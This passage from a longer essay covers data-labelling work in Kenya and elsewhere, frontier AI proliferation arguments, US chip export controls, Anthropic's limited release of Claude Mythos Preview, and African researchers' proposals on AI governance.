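Outsourced workers in rich countries can lose their jobs in the same way. A contractor in Barcelona dismissed 2,062 people in 2025 after losing its moderation work for Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). But Spain's main unions had negotiated a redundancy package for them, while Sama had never recognised an independent union.

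### Whether data work is extractive

Most of the evidence on ordinary labelling suggests that workers would not be better off without these jobs. Venezuelans earned more reliably online than in local jobs. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (2021), David Atkin and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which people offered training and a job referral by Sama later earned more than a comparison group. This evidence counts against the common criticism that the industry is extractive, like a mine that ships ore abroad and leaves little behind, if critics mean that the jobs leave workers worse off.

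The defence is much weaker for graphic material. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in 144 former Facebook moderators, and that 81% of the cases were severe or worse. They had volunteered for assessment as part of a lawsuit, so the figures do not show how common the disorder is among all moderators. But someone who takes such a job cannot easily judge the harm in advance, so their agreement to the wage is weak evidence that they gained from the job.

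Pay can also be better than the local alternatives and still be unfairly low. At $12.50 an hour, OpenAI's $200,000 would have bought 16,000 hours of work. Paying workers $2 more for each of those hours would have cost $32,000 before tax and more than doubled a junior labeller's take-home pay. OpenAI, which was reportedly discussing a $29 billion valuation by January 2023, could easily have afforded this, but the workers would have benefited only if Sama had passed the money on.

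Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers, found that Sama paid more than the minimum wage in Kenya and Uganda but less than independent estimates of a living wage. In Kenya the lowest salary was $238 a month. Sama's own calculation of a living wage left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. Sama gave no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years, and "benched" workers between contracts without pay. Some workers said fear of being benched stopped them from complaining.

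Fairwork gave Sama three points out of ten, down from five in 2023, when Fairwork had awarded points for promises. Fairwork's researchers could not recruit workers through the company and found 32 through unions, other contacts and a public appeal, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked evidence that Sama met the standard.

The word "extractive" best describes how little the work leaves behind. Malagasy firms had less chance to learn than South Korean firms did, because their French clients tightly controlled production and left few management jobs for local people. Workers could move sideways, for instance from labelling to moderation, but rarely upwards. The industry has taught some skills, since Malagasy firms that had run call centres were able to add data work. India's software companies also began with outsourced work, but they did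 programming, which teaches far more than tagging photographs.

### Expert raters and automated labels

AI models can now do much of the simplest labelling. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT classified tweets and news articles more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) described training a chatbot with another model's judgments, instead of people's, about which answers were less harmful. Such methods could spare people from reading disturbing material, but they would also remove the income that Sama's workers had protested about losing.

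Gray and Suri had expected automation to keep creating new tasks for people as it eliminated old ones. This has happened to some extent, as developers now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge answers that an untrained person could not assess. These jobs pay much better but are not much more secure. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Mercor, a company that recruits such raters, had moved some contractors to a project with the same tasks at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Some had previously earned up to $60 an hour on other projects.

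Suppliers are insecure as well. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wound down its work with the labelling company Scale AI in June 2025, days after Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* describes shorter contracts and shrinking margins across the industry.

Expert rating might suit the many graduates in Venezuela and Madagascar who now do work far below their training, if clients are willing to hire them. People hired to draw boxes around pedestrians are less likely to be able to move into it. Kenya's president, William Ruto, has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services, and in 2025 parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for abuses of workers' rights. Some clients might stay in Nairobi if liability were limited, but they could still replace labellers with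 a cheaper model.

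## Proliferation as a regulatory problem and its use in access policy, 2022 to 2026

In 2018 Dafoe suggested that leading developers might need to keep their AI capabilities from spreading, because a close race would tempt them to neglect safety. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI governance researchers paid more attention to a different danger, that criminals or terrorists might obtain a powerful model they could never afford to train. By January 2025 the US government had written a rule limiting how many AI chips most countries could import, citing "unchecked proliferation" as one reason.

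### Expensive to train and cheap to copy

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the argument in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Its 24 authors came from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from universities and think tanks in North America and Britain. They included Korinek, who had written with Stiglitz about AI and poor countries two years earlier. The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon.

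The "proliferation problem" arose because far more people could afford to misuse an advanced AI model than to make one. In 2023, training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished model was vastly cheaper. People might get access to a model's parameters if the developer published them or a thief stole them. Other teams might also reproduce the model, which at that time usually took one or two years.

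Some of the examples of proliferation that Anderljung and colleagues gave were alarming. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. OpenFold was not an alarming example. Outside researchers published it two years after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a similar program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and it ran faster and needed much less training data. An economist would call OpenFold a textbook case of diffusion, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that some of their examples might be harmless or beneficial.

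Anderljung and colleagues named criminals, terrorists and adversary governments as the dangerous users. They did not list poor countries, so their paper does not support the charge that the field saw AI in such countries as a hazard in itself. But measures against criminals also affect hospitals. They called open release potentially "an important public good" and noted that nearly all attempts to stop harmful uses of AI also hinder good ones, but they did not ask which users would lose the most.

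They did try to keep the restrictions narrow by matching them to the danger:

- If tests find that a model is very unlikely to pose severe risks, it needs no extra limits.
- If the tests are inconclusive, the developer should keep the parameters from high-risk recipients and watch for problems, perhaps for 12 months.
- If a model has both dangerous and safe uses, the developer might check customers' identities or allow only beneficial uses.
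- If the developer cannot contain a severe danger, it should not release the model at all.

Under this scheme, a pupil in Nigeria could keep practising English with a chatbot, but a biologist there might have more trouble getting access. A company that checks its customers has to decide which laboratories to trust, and it may know little about those outside rich countries.

### How falling costs spread capabilities

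Capabilities would spread even without theft or open release, because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years, and better algorithms had halved the computing needed for this task every nine months. Together, these cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, close to the 3.8 that the ImageNet prices imply.

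Pilz and colleagues express the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment of *i* dollars as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ gives the number of computing operations the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance those operations achieve. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given investment buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders improve too.

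Suppose a model with some useful ability costs $64 million to train today, and efficiency doubles every year. A large developer can spend $64 million on a model, a medium-sized company $4 million, and a university laboratory $62,500.

| Years from now | Cost of the ability | Who can now afford it | What $64 million buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $64 million | Large developer | $64 million of training |
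| 4 | $4 million | Medium-sized company | $1 billion |
| 10 | $62,500 | University laboratory | $66 billion |

The laboratory gets the ability after ten years, or after about five and a half if costs fall at the faster ImageNet rate. Even then it trails the developer, which can still buy 1,024 times as much training. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest developers had been doubling their spending on training compute about every two years. If the developer did this while the laboratory's spending stayed constant, the developer's advantage would grow by a factor of 32 in a decade.

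How much this matters depends on the task. Programs have recognised more than 99% of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a better program adds almost nothing and latecomers can catch up. In share trading or a lawsuit, by contrast, the side with a slightly better model may win nearly everything. A poor country may therefore fall steadily behind in AI and still get most of the benefit for tasks where performance has a ceiling, which might include reading X-rays or translating official forms. On Pérez's account, however, newcomers would find little profit in tasks that everyone can already do well, because the technology is mature.

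Pilz and colleagues mostly distinguish between capabilities in general, which "diffuse", and dangerous ones, which "proliferate", but most of their advice is about danger. They recommend using the months or years between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. Governments could, for instance, repair software or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. Pilz and colleagues say that the economic effects need more research, and their model includes large, medium and small spenders but no countries.

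### Compute for the Global South

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that officials can count. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and the large data centres that house them are hard to hide.

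This makes chips convenient to ration, but Sastry and colleagues also considered how to spread them more widely. They distinguished "negative redistribution", which makes it harder for particular countries to get compute, from "positive redistribution", which gives more to countries that have little. They discussed three proposals of the second kind for the Global South. Rich countries could provide money and training to help poorer ones learn to build and run data centres, or several countries could build one together. Because both would take years, the third proposal is to reserve part of the world's existing capacity for poorer countries at a subsidised price in the meantime.

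Sastry and colleagues recognised that donated chips would often be of little use, because a large data centre also needs specialists, water and a great deal of electricity. Development economists would call this a problem of absorptive capacity. Sastry and colleagues wrote in a footnote that detailed recommendations for building that capacity were beyond the scope of the paper and "beyond the authors' own capacities". They pointed to existing programmes in civilian nuclear power and seabed mining.

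The admission is honest, but it is also good evidence for the critics. The 19 authors included experts on chips, law and catastrophic risk, and one researcher from a Kenyan programme, George Gor, but apparently nobody who felt able to explain how a country learns to run a new industry, a subject on which Amsden and Wade had written long books. Still, the paper cites Birhane and has a subsection on the needs of the Global South, whereas Dafoe's agenda had a few sentences on them.

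Other footnotes explain why the two kinds of redistribution may conflict. A policymaker might want compute to stay in countries whose governments can prevent theft and misuse. But these countries tend to be rich, so a seemingly neutral rule would mostly deny compute to poor countries. Sastry and colleagues suggested helping poorer governments become more capable, which would reduce the conflict. They also noted an argument that agreements on AI become harder to reach as more countries acquire large amounts of compute. That argument, which goes back to the models of competitive races in *Racing to the Precipice*, counts against sharing compute with any country, however responsible.

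### Nuclear models in research on AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz searched for such works, so the number does not measure their share of the field. Hatz judges that nuclear models seem dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. They matter less elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act, for example, borrows from product safety law.

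Many of the 43 works use nuclear history as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one work attributes the rejection to a belief that the plan would preserve American dominance. It concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Poorer countries may resent such an agreement just as much, but they have less power to block it.

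Several proposals rely on a group of technologically advanced countries to control the supply of chips. Hatz warns that this could deepen the divide between countries that have the technology and those that do not. Critics have long made the same complaint about nuclear controls. Some proposals offer something in return, as the NPT did. In "Chips for Peace" (2024), Cullen O'Keefe suggested that members regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and withhold chips from countries that refuse to join.

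*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) made nonproliferation one of three parts of a plan for American security. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data-labelling company Scale AI. The other two parts were to make the United States more competitive and to deter any country from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence, by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The nonproliferation part targets "rogue actors" such as terrorists. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it was not about restricting other superpowers, and that the United States might even coordinate with China on it.

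Private authors wrote the strategy, and it did not by itself change any country's access. But it suggests that most countries, lacking AI industries, would live under controls that the superpowers had agreed on. The superpowers would deter each other and jointly keep dangerous technology from criminals in other countries. The Soviet Union and the United States treated nuclear weapons in much the same way, except that they offered other states a treaty to sign.

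### Chip controls and the AI Diffusion Framework

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. In 2023 it began to require licences for sales to many more countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and poorer countries such as Pakistan, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains that officials feared Chinese organisations would rent chips abroad over the internet or buy them through shell companies.

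After months of negotiation, the Emirati company G42 got its chips in return for selling its stakes in Chinese firms, removing its Huawei equipment and entering a partnership with Microsoft. Cardoso and Faletto had described this kind of bargain. The Emirates could make it because they had money to invest and a choice of suppliers, whereas Laos has much less of either.

Officials found it too slow to negotiate with one country at a time, so in its last week the Biden administration published general rules, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The name is curious. On its page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, promised "responsible diffusion" and also warned of the "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest computing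 clusters. The rule put every country in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Imports of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Japan, Britain, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | About 150, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or twice that with a US agreement |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Effectively none |

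All 18 countries in the first tier were rich. South Korea and Taiwan, leading examples of technological catch-up, were included largely because the chip industry depended on them. But the second tier contained NATO members such as Poland, so the rule did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. The third tier included some of the world's poorest countries, such as the Central African Republic, Haiti and Somalia, which the United States had placed under arms embargoes because of wars and abuses unrelated to AI.

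The cap was far higher than most poor countries could have used. It was the same for every country in the second tier, so it allowed Malawi one chip for every 440 people and India one for every 29,000. The White House said that orders of up to about 1,700 chips would need no licence and would not count towards the cap, so a hospital or university could have bought what it needed. The Carnegie Endowment expected the rule mainly to affect the few countries that wanted to build very large data centres. India was the clearest case, and Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

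The exceptions may have mattered more than the cap. An approved company based in a first-tier country could put up to 7% of its computing power in any single second-tier country, as long as it followed security rules and kept no more than a quarter of its total outside the first tier. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million chips could have placed 70,000 in India without BIS counting them against the country's basic cap, which was lower than 70,000 for all Indian buyers without special status combined. Indian companies could also apply for special status, but they had to satisfy the US government on security and human rights. India would have received plenty of compute, mostly in data centers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

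Whether this is a problem depends on what a country wants from AI. Someone in Delhi who only needs a fast and reliable service can get it from an American data centre. An Indian firm hoping to compete with Amazon would have found the rule a serious obstacle. Azmeh and colleagues found that foreign data centres create few skilled jobs, which strengthens the second complaint.

The rule also limited exports of the parameters of very advanced models, though no existing model was large enough to qualify. It exempted open-weight models.

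### Opposition, withdrawal and replacement

American companies objected most loudly. Oracle called the rule the most destructive ever to hit its industry. Oracle and Nvidia had cloud services and chips to sell, but they also argued that second-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials answered that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) warned that the rule would push countries to build computing systems without American technology. The German think tank MERICS said the rule smacked of "Cold War thinking" and treated AI like a stockpile of strategic weapons.

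Most of these objections were about American sales and influence, and hardly any about growth in poorer countries. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Delhi defence research institute MP-IDSA, pointed out that second-tier countries would have to bring their policies into line with Washington's to get more compute. India's government chose to bargain, and in February 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to prepare a joint plan for bringing American AI infrastructure to India.

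The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, just before companies had to start complying. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* attributes the decision partly to the rule's paperwork burden and partly to the damage to relations with second-tier countries. If concern about those relations did contribute, those countries had some influence on the decision, although lobbying by Nvidia and Oracle explains it at least as well.

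Controls continued after the withdrawal. American officials still worried that traders would smuggle chips to China through Southeast Asia, and in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring its own permits to re-export American AI chips. Malaysia thus helped enforce American policy, presumably to protect its data-centre industry from stricter controls.

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules and began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also required licences for chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. According to Tang's *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (2026), the aim was to stop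 China from gaining access to American chips through data centres abroad. By early December the department had also formally repealed the Diffusion Framework (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026).

The new rule is narrower than the framework because it does not apply to most countries in the framework's second tier. But a Brazilian company now needs a licence to import advanced chips. A company with headquarters in the United States does not need one, even for a data centre in São Paulo, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. This exemption makes sense if the danger is smuggling, because American officials can punish an American company more easily than a Brazilian one. It also gives American companies an advantage over Brazilian competitors in Brazil. Four of the five countries are middle-income members of the Global South, and the American government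 restricted them because chips might reach China through them. It did not claim that Brazilians or Indonesians would themselves misuse AI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Companies can restrict access without a government order. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack into computer systems. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

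This was close to what Anderljung and colleagues had recommended in 2023 for a model with both dangerous and safe uses, but it was short-lived. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In November it released a newer model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in those fields.

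Anthropic's restriction was aimed at hackers and did not single out poorer countries. A two-month delay would have done most users there very little harm, and they benefit whenever a large software company fixes a flaw and sends out an update. The restriction mainly disadvantages organisations that write their own software and were not selected for access. A mobile-money company in East Africa, for example, cannot rely on Microsoft to check its payment system. If attackers got a comparable model before the company did, the restriction would have protected other people but left the company's customers exposed. Anthropic could reduce this risk by including such companies early. A company that is left out cannot appeal under any treaty or licensing procedure.

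### The dispute over nonproliferation

The case for restricting access is strongest where a few people anywhere could do enormous harm, as Bostrom's work had already suggested. Nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public, and some attacks are easier to carry out than to defend against. Pilz and colleagues note that even an excellent model might not quickly find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. In such cases, delaying access may be the only protection for poor and rich countries alike.

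Critics reply that nuclear nonproliferation is a bad guide to the problem. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave three reasons:

- Nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important military use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas people can use AI in almost every part of the economy.
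- A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but smugglers have taken many of them to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number that a developer needs.
- Even one old bomb transforms a country's position in the world. AI becomes more valuable by degrees.

The first point matters most for poorer countries, because a broad restriction on AI gives up far more than one on uranium. The second is less convincing. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a handful of companies dominate the chip supply for now, and even a control that leaks can delay a rival, which they themselves say export controls do. Their doubts about whether AI helps people build weapons have also become weaker, at least for cyberattacks, since Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

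They would prefer to extend bodies that already set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and ITU. This would suit poorer countries in one way, because every member state has a vote in both, whereas other countries had no vote on the US Diffusion Framework. But standards work when manufacturers want to comply with them, and they would not stop a criminal who had downloaded a model.

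A further objection is that AI has no line between peaceful and military use as clear as the one in nuclear technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a country can run a nuclear power station on imported fuel without ever enriching uranium to bomb grade. The United States can therefore help other countries generate electricity while withholding the steps that lead to a weapon. Letting people use an AI model over the internet comes fairly close to this arrangement. The developer keeps the parameters, can refuse dangerous requests and can cut off customers who make them, while a clinic in Malawi can still use the model to get a diagnosis.

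This arrangement resolves much of the conflict between diffusion and proliferation, but it creates a new dependence on the supplier. The supplier can raise its prices, stop supporting a language, or withdraw from a country, and it may do so because its own government tells it to. Non-aligned states have made a similar complaint about nuclear suppliers for decades.

### What open-weight models change

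Users of an open-weight model depend much less on its developer. Once a hospital has downloaded the parameters, nobody can take them away, and local engineers can adapt the model to Chichewa without asking permission. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and trail the strongest closed ones by some months. A country that cannot buy access to the latest American model, or does not want to, therefore has a fairly good alternative that is free to license.

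In its criticism of the Diffusion Framework, CSIS predicted that caps on chips would encourage second-tier countries to build on open models, with China as their leading supplier, and so weaken the American position the rule was meant to protect. The prediction is plausible, but the framework never took full effect, so it cannot have caused the spread of Chinese models since then. Price and quality are simpler explanations for that spread.

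Chip controls still matter to people who use open models, because running the models takes chips. Anderljung and colleagues noted that the most advanced models could seldom run on consumer hardware, although some impressive models could already run on a portable device. A hospital may manage with a single server, but a national health service that wants to answer millions of questions a day must buy or rent many chips. Open models therefore help small users most, while larger users remain exposed to US chip controls.

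Open models also weaken the security case for some restrictions. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that evaluators call an ability dangerous only if it makes serious harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. By that test, a company gains little safety by withholding a model that is no better at hacking than one anybody can download. The Diffusion Framework followed similar reasoning, since its threshold for controlled models was designed to rise as open models improved.

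Restricting an ability that open models lack can work for about as long as open models take to catch up. A few months may be enough to repair widely used software, which is why the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview was a reasonable policy. A few months would do little to prepare the world for an engineered virus, because vaccines and hospitals take much longer to provide. Anyone who takes that danger seriously has good reason to oppose the open release of any model that could seriously help create such a virus, even though poorer countries would lose a useful tool. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving the parameters of such models only to responsible researchers. Unless universities in Lilongwe and Jakarta can qualify as easily as those in Oxford, this restriction will burden poorer countries more than the danger requires.

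## Replies from Global South researchers and governments, 2023 to 2026

Rich countries and their companies have made most of the decisions about who may use powerful AI models or buy the chips to run them. From 2023, several African researchers argued that this arrangement was unwise as well as unfair. Some of them wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Dafoe's group, and took the danger of catastrophe seriously.

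### Small forums and wide ones

In 2023, Adan asked in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* why rich countries preferred to discuss AI among themselves. Governments were then discussing it mainly in the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. Adan counted only Mexico, Turkey, Brazil, India and Senegal as Global South countries among the Global Partnership's 29 members.

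Adan accepted that small forums have three advantages. A few similar governments can agree more quickly. Only a few countries host the leading AI companies, so agreement among them might remove most of the danger for now. And other countries often adopt the rules later, as more than 130 did with a minimum corporate tax rate that governments first discussed in the OECD and the G20.

The tax example is less encouraging than it sounds. Kenya and Nigeria refused to sign the tax deal in 2021, and two years later African countries won a vote in the UN General Assembly to start work on a separate tax convention there. This supports Adan's side of the argument, for which the post gave five reasons:

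- AI capabilities spread, so an agreement among today's leaders will probably fail unless it expands. If one country lets somebody publish a program that helps people design biological weapons, every country is in danger.
- Governments that join early are more likely to stay committed.
- Countries left out may join a rival group. China had just announced an AI study group within BRICS, the bloc it forms with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa.
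- Poorer countries have useful expertise, for instance in collecting and labelling data.
- AI made in a few countries affects people everywhere, so it is wrong to give most of them no say.

Only the last reason is about fairness. The other four appeal to the interests of rich governments, the readers Adan wanted to persuade.

The historical evidence for early inclusion is weak. Adan blamed mistrust among excluded countries for the failure of two agreements, one on investment and one on counterfeit goods, but Europeans did more to stop both than poorer countries did. The investment agreement collapsed in 1998 after France withdrew, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

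Adan also warned that mistrust might grow if the first agreements stressed dangers such as "technology proliferation" that governments see as conflicting with economic development. The United States made this mistake in January 2025, when it cited proliferation as a reason to cap chip sales to about 150 countries.

### Four ways a poorer country could matter

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan of the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, disputed what they saw as a common assumption, that Global South countries can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. Nearly all the research they knew of was about the United States, China and Europe. When Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, advertised for policy specialists in 2023, it preferred people who knew the United States, the European Union, Britain or China.

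Abungu and colleagues argued that poorer countries could host the computers that train dangerous models, supply the human feedback used in training, adapt open models, and shape international rules. They called a model dangerous if it outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands its strategic situation, but does not share human values.

Abungu and colleagues drew their evidence on computers mostly from India. The Indian government had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. The fastest, AIRAWAT, was at C-DAC, which had also built the PARAM, and ranked 75th in the world in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in India over ten years. A site needed only about ten megawatts to host an AI supercomputer. Abungu and colleagues admitted that companies seemed to prefer training near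 home, citing OpenAI's training of GPT-4 in Iowa.

Events have supported this claim, though for a reason Abungu and colleagues did not foresee. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they could use American chips they could not buy in China. Malaysia became important enough that the US government wanted its help in policing chip exports, though hosting data centres has so far given Malaysia more duties than influence. Abungu and colleagues had also thought India unlikely to face limits on advanced chips, but thirteen months later the American framework included it in the capped group.

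The argument about human feedback has held up less well. Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments could raise the minimum wage for data workers, require more counselling, and tax the outsourcing firms, to help workers and make highly capable AI more expensive to build. But data work is far too small a part of the cost for these measures to raise the total much. OpenAI's contracts with Sama, which were for labelled text and not strictly for feedback, came to about $200,000, while training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars. Doubling the price of the labels would have added about 1% at most. Abungu and colleagues conceded that the largest companies might pay the extra cost.

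A tax on human feedback might also make AI more dangerous. Developers use feedback partly to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so a higher price gives them a reason to use less of it. They can also move the work elsewhere, as Meta did when it left Sama, or use another model's judgments instead. Abungu and colleagues knew about this substitute in 2023 but expected people to keep a major role.

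On open models, they described how cheaply a small team could imitate a strong system. Researchers made the chatbot Vicuna by further training Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. Graded by GPT-4, Vicuna's answers scored 92% as high as ChatGPT's. Closer tests showed that such copies had learned ChatGPT's confident style better than its knowledge, though later methods narrowed the gap. India had plenty of people who could do this work. Its programmers contributed 24.2% of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 14% from the United States. African countries were far behind, and Kenya ranked last of 62 countries in one index of AI capacity.

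Abungu and colleagues were right that useful adaptation would happen in the Global South, since open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones and engineers in Chile have built a regional model on Llama. It is less clear why the location matters, because further training is so cheap that a criminal could do it almost anywhere, and the company that publishes the original model decides what there is to adapt. Abungu and colleagues proposed that developers who adapt the most advanced models should assess the risks and, where these are severe, obtain approval before release. Such rules would constrain honest firms in Bangalore but not criminals, and they would also apply to the local engineers who, in Foster's account, learn by adapting foreign models.

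Much of the evidence in the paper concerns Singapore, which ranked third in the same index and is one of the world's richest countries. The rest of the technical case is mainly about India and a few countries with large data centres.

### The climate and patent precedents

Abungu and colleagues argued that far more countries could influence international rules. They based this on two negotiations in which governments of poorer countries had united behind a simple argument.

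At the 2015 climate conference in Paris, India argued that rich countries had caused most of the warming and should leave others room to grow. India was the third-largest emitter and still depended on coal. Under Article 4 of the final agreement, developed countries should take the lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such cuts over time.

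The other precedent concerns medicines. The TRIPS agreement required patents, including those on drugs, to last at least 20 years. As AIDS spread in South Africa, Brazil and elsewhere, African governments argued that public health should come before patents. In November 2001, World Trade Organization members accepted in the Doha Declaration that a government may license a local company to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent, and may decide for itself when this is justified. A 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import such copies.

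The Doha Declaration was a success, but the import rule achieved little. Its paperwork was so burdensome that only Rwanda is known to have used the rule, to import AIDS drugs from Canada in 2008. Moon's study had found a similar gap between the same agreement's promises on technology transfer and what followed.

In both cases poorer countries won exemptions from rules that others wanted. The precedents are therefore good evidence that these countries could weaken an AI agreement, but much weaker evidence that they could strengthen one. Abungu and colleagues warned that if governments believed highly capable AI was essential for development, they might support looser international rules, relax their privacy laws to attract AI companies, and keep data work cheap. Some governments were already being told this. A 2018 report by the consultancy Access Partnership and the University of Pretoria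 cited a forecast that AI could double American and Chinese growth rates by 2035, and said that even a fraction of this would transform African economies.

India also had bargaining power in Paris because an agreement without such a large emitter would have achieved much less. No single African country has a comparable position in AI. Most would have to act through a group such as the African Union or the Group of 77.

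### Blind spots and weak links

Birhane, Mohamed and the other decolonial critics had asked who was entitled to decide what AI is for. Abungu and colleagues assumed that their readers found an AI catastrophe plausible, and questioned whether researchers who feared one were looking in the right places. They considered the harms that Arun and Png had described to be important but outside the subject of their own paper. They thought the field was failing by its own standard, and called the neglect of the Global South a blind spot that policymakers could not safely ignore.

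This makes the criticism harder to ignore for researchers who care only about human extinction. They can set aside a complaint about Facebook's maps of Africa, but not the possibility that somebody could train a dangerous model in a country the field has never studied.

The obvious objection is that this approach values poor countries only for the trouble they might cause. Abungu and colleagues open with a quotation about the danger of a single "weak link", and later offer ways to stop poorer countries from becoming weak links. Malawi has no large data centres and few AI engineers, so their technical arguments give little reason to include it. Some of their proposals are also hard to defend from a poorer country's point of view. They suggest that lenders and donors could use conditions on loans and aid to persuade governments to tax data work. They also recommend conferences to teach officials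 that highly capable AI might not be good for development, but do not propose that the organisers learn from the officials.

Abungu and colleagues could answer that they never claimed this was the only reason to listen to poorer countries, and Adan states the moral reason in the blog post. A country whose cooperation others need can also ask for something in return. States without nuclear weapons obtained the promise of civilian technology in Article IV because the nuclear powers wanted their signatures. The paper does not discuss what poorer countries should demand. The objection therefore succeeds against several of its proposals, but not against its main argument.

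### Safety problems in Africa

Abungu and Adan also co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), a broader project with 25 authors. The paper begins with the harms that AI could do to Africans. It groups them under the three categories of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after the first AI summit: malicious use, malfunction, and risks to society as a whole. They include problems that the early agendas had hardly mentioned. Fraudsters in Ghana imitate relatives' voices to steal mobile money. Power cuts could interrupt a diagnostic system while a patient is waiting. A chatbot at the telecoms company MTN has taken over work from call-centre staff, in an industry that earns Ghana about $200 million a year.

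Few governments had responded. In a survey of 41 African countries that ended in November 2023, only 11 showed any activity, by government or anyone else, on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Only Kenya had all three types of activity: laws or policies, government action, and private initiatives. The African Union did more in July 2024, when it called for technical safety standards and an annual safety conference in its continental strategy.

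Segun and colleagues proposed five measures:

- Governments would base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm.
- An African AI safety institute would test models and study risks on the continent.
- Schools, universities and campaigns would teach the public about AI.
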